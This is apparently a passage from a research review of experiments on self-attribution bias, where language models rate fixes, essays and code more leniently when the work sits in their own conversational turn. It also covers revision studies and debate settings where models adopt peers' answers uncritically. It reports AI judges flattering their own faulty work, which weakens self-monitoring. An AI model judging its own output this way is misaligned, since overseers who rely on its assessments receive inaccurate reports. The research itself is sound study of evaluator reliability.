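*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a written label. Ten models produced work, such as fixes for faulty software, and then rated it. Sometimes the fix was pasted into the user's message in a new conversation. Other times it was in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The fix was the same in each case, so differences in quality or style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

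The models rated their work more favorably when it appeared in their own turn, mainly when the work was bad. The researchers measured how often a model would rate a fix that passed the software's tests above one that failed, given a random pair. The rate was 99% when the model rated each fix in a new conversation, 92% when the fix was in its previous turn, and 89% when it rated the fix in the same reply that contained it.

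In a new conversation, the same model could spot the failures, so it can't simply have misunderstood the problem in the same way twice. That rules out one of the most common explanations for why a judge votes for its own wrong answer.

Placing another model's fix in the judge's turn had almost no effect in this test, and the separation stayed at 99%. Crossing actual with attributed authorship therefore suggested that favoring needs both. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models recognize their own work in some way. This fits the finding that some models can detect when an experimenter has written part of their response, because the words don't match what they were about to write. A judge might notice in the same way that a fix placed in its turn isn't its own. The ratings alone don't show whether the models could have said which fixes were theirs.

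The pattern wasn't universal. A model rated essays it hadn't written as less harmful when the researchers placed them in its own turn. Placement alone could therefore make a model more lenient, at least when the text didn't have to pass a test.

Telling a model who wrote a piece of code had little effect on how risky the model rated it. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the model was told that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author.

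Labels could have had an effect of similar size in this study and in the one by Chae and colleagues, whose labels were also only words. Half a point out of ten is 5% of the scale, which is between the 2% shift for research proposals and the 7% shift for story ingredients, and closer to the 7%. The results seem to conflict because half a point looks small beside the effect of placement. Code also contains flaws that a judge can point to, and a label probably has less effect when the judge has something definite to check.

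### Correcting a draft and changing one's mind

If a model judges work in its own turn leniently, it might also resist corrections to that work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the researchers offered an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. That model then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation.

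Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of about five points was within the margin of error and in the opposite direction from self-favoring. In an earlier pilot, the researchers told two models either that a draft was theirs or that another AI had written it. The models accepted 44.3% of the edits when told the draft was theirs and 43.5% when told it was another AI's.

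The main comparison has a weakness that the software experiment avoids, because the second decision came from a different model, which might be stricter or more lenient in general. Llama rejected 15% of the edits to its own drafts, while other models rejected 44% of those to the same drafts. This gap is better evidence about the other models than about Llama. The four models were also fairly weak, chosen because stronger models seldom break such simple instructions.

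The tasks also differ, because a model rating its own work has to judge its quality, while a model accepting an edit only has to agree with a suggestion, which chat models do readily. When models did reject a good edit to their own work, they almost always pointed to a flaw in the edit. One objected that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. A model gave preferring the original as its reason in only one of 39 rejections, although the reason a model gives may not be what drove its decision.

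*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied models that exchange answers to a problem and then revise them, with each answer marked as the model's own or a peer's. The models uncritically adopted a peer's answer far more often than they clung to their own. Removing the marks reduced both tendencies, so the models were responding to whose answer it was, mostly by favoring the peer's.
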